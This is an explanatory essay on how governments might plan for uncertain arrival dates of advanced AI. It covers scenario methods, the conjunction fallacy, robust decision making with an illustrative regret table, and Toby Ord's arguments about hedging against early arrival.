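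One way to choose scenarios is to find the questions on which experts' forecasts depend. Sarma and colleagues identify three: whether larger versions of current systems can reach AGI, how quickly businesses will adopt AI, and how fast capability will grow once AI helps with research. Two possible answers to each question would give eight combinations. They reduce the possibilities to four positions that people actually hold:

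- Current methods are enough, and AGI arrives in the late 2020s or early 2030s.
- Current methods need some important improvements, and AGI arrives between the mid-2030s and the 2040s.
- Deep learning reaches fundamental limits, and AGI arrives in the 2050s or later.
- AI may advance quickly, but economic transformation takes until the 2040s or later.

The last position concerns the spread of AI through the economy, so a planner can combine it with any of the others.

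The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, has set out four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by a large international group of experts, likewise treats slower, continued and faster progress as plausible by 2030. Sarma and colleagues describe how the previous edition needed two updates within a year because capabilities were advancing too fast for its annual schedule.

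These scenarios usually carry no probabilities. Scenario writers may disagree about the numbers while agreeing that each possibility deserves preparation, and officials might ignore a dangerous case if it were given a low probability. A detailed scenario is also very unlikely to happen exactly as written. If it has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the chance that the whole sequence happens is about 11%. Requiring each step to happen in an exact month makes that chance much smaller.

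Detail makes a scenario seem more likely to readers. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations completely in the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. The invasion supplied a cause, which made the break easier to imagine.

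*AI 2027* had the same advantage over a table of percentiles, which may help explain why so many readers took it for a prediction. Presenting several scenarios reduces this risk, but readers may then assume that the middle one is the most likely, or that each of four has a 25% chance. It makes much more sense to assign probabilities to broad classes such as "slows" and "continues" than to individual stories, because the classes together cover nearly every possibility. Publishing those probabilities beside the stories would help readers distinguish the estimates from the illustrations.

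Scenarios are also useful for asking what a decision would change. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official can't tell from a 20% chance of some event whether a particular policy would raise or lower that chance. They suggest conditional questions instead, such as how arrival dates would differ under different levels of investment or after a diplomatic agreement.

### Testing plans against several dates

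Robust decision making starts from plans instead of probabilities. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed it in the early 2000s for problems where experts can't agree on the odds. The planner lists several plans, uses a model to test each one against many possible futures, and looks for conditions shared by the futures where it fails. The planner then changes the plan to address those failures and tests it again.

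Suppose that a government has a fixed budget to prepare for AI that can do most office work. The emergency plan spends everything on measures that are ready within a year, such as stronger computer security. The long-term plan trains specialists and builds testing laboratories, which takes eight years. The mixed plan divides the money. The invented scores below show how much of the possible harm each plan prevents, out of 100:

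| Plan | Arrival in 2028 | Arrival in 2035 | Arrival in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 70 | 40 | 20 | 70 |
| Long-term | 5 | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| Mixed | 50 | 65 | 70 | 20 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's score and the best score available for that arrival date. If AI arrives in 2028, the long-term plan prevents 65 points less harm than the emergency plan. The mixed plan is not the best for any arrival date, but its regret is at most 20 points.

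The table also shows that a planner may need only a rough estimate of timelines. If 2035 and 2050 are equally likely, the mixed plan has the highest average score whenever the chance of arrival in 2028 is between 28% and 65%. Below 28% the long-term plan does better, and above 65% the emergency plan does. Two officials who put that chance at 35% and 60% can therefore choose the same plan without agreeing on the forecast.

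At 20%, the long-term plan averages 69 points and the mixed plan 64. A government might still choose the mixed plan, accepting five points less on average to avoid a one-in-five chance of being almost completely unprepared. That choice depends on how bad an early failure would be, which timeline forecasts don't measure.

Since the long-term plan fails only when AI arrives early, the planner could keep part of its budget in reserve and spend it on emergency measures if progress speeds up. Suppose this raises the plan's score for 2028 from 5 to 35 and lowers the other two scores by five points each. The revised plan then beats the mixed plan on average whenever the chance of arrival in 2028 is below about 45%, whereas the original plan did so only below 28%.

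A reserve needs a clear trigger. Sarma and colleagues suggest reassessing plans when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when it automates more than half of AI research. The first is already close, since GPT-6 Astra's 50% time horizon of about 40 hours is one doubling short of two work weeks. A trigger helps only if it leaves enough time to act before the event. If AI research speeds up sharply after the trigger, a measure that takes a year may come too late.

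Some preparations are useful almost regardless of when advanced AI arrives. The RAND review gives as examples technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, monitoring of their capabilities and forums for international cooperation. The case for strict near-term safety rules depends more on early arrival, while the case for waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on late arrival. Even waiting requires some early work, because governments can take years to set up retraining programmes and unemployment insurance that could cope with a sudden shock.

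Preparing too early also has drawbacks. Rules written for AI that doesn't arrive can favour large companies that can afford to comply, discourage open-source development and slow down useful research. These losses are spread over many people and hard to see, so planners can easily give them too little weight. Sarma and colleagues also caution that, taken to extremes, the argument from catastrophic risk could justify almost any amount of precautionary spending.

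Robust decision making still depends on judgement. Somebody has to choose the futures and estimate the scores, and a plan can look robust because the list leaves out the future in which it fails. Choosing the plan with the smallest worst-case regret also ignores probabilities, so one extremely unlikely future can determine the result. Checking which probabilities would change the decision, as in the example, guards against this.

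### Does a wide band excuse inaction?

A minister who hears that transformative AI may arrive in 3 years or in 100 could conclude that nobody knows anything and do nothing. Ord expects this reaction in the Forethought essay. One of the two mistakes he sees behind it is picking the most convenient date because it falls within the range of credible dates. He compares this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because that is also a credible outcome.

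The other mistake is to wait until the uncertainty is gone. Ord thinks it will probably last until AI is already transforming the world, when only the bluntest responses will be left. In the example above, waiting would do worse than the long-term plan on every date.

Ord recommends hedging against early arrival by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He wants governments, academics and civil society to hedge much more. But he thinks people who already work on AI risk may be betting on early arrival instead of hedging, at the expense of projects that take years, such as founding a research field or training students.

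In arguing for long projects, Ord reasons that a project useful only if it finishes before transformative AI arrives loses expected value in proportion to the chance that it finishes too late. He gives a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years, so a five-year project keeps 80% of its expected value. If it was originally twice as valuable as the best quick alternative, it would still be the better choice.

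Kokotajlo's forecast in the same essay is for a slightly different milestone, and its median was only four years away. Under that forecast, a five-year project would keep less than half of its value, so the project that was twice as valuable would be slightly worse than the quick one. Ord's advice on long projects therefore depends on accepting a band like his, though long projects several times as valuable as anything quicker would still be worthwhile under Kokotajlo's forecast.

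Someone can also accept Ord's band and still focus on early dates. Work on an emergency response to AI may remain useful if AI arrives late, whereas a training programme that produces its first graduates in 2034 won't help if AI arrives in 2028. Early arrival may also be more dangerous, which would make each hour of preparation for it worth more. On the other hand, fewer people are likely to work on problems that become urgent only in the 2040s, and plans built around today's companies and officials may be useless by then. One person may have to choose one kind of work, but a government or a large funder can pay for both.
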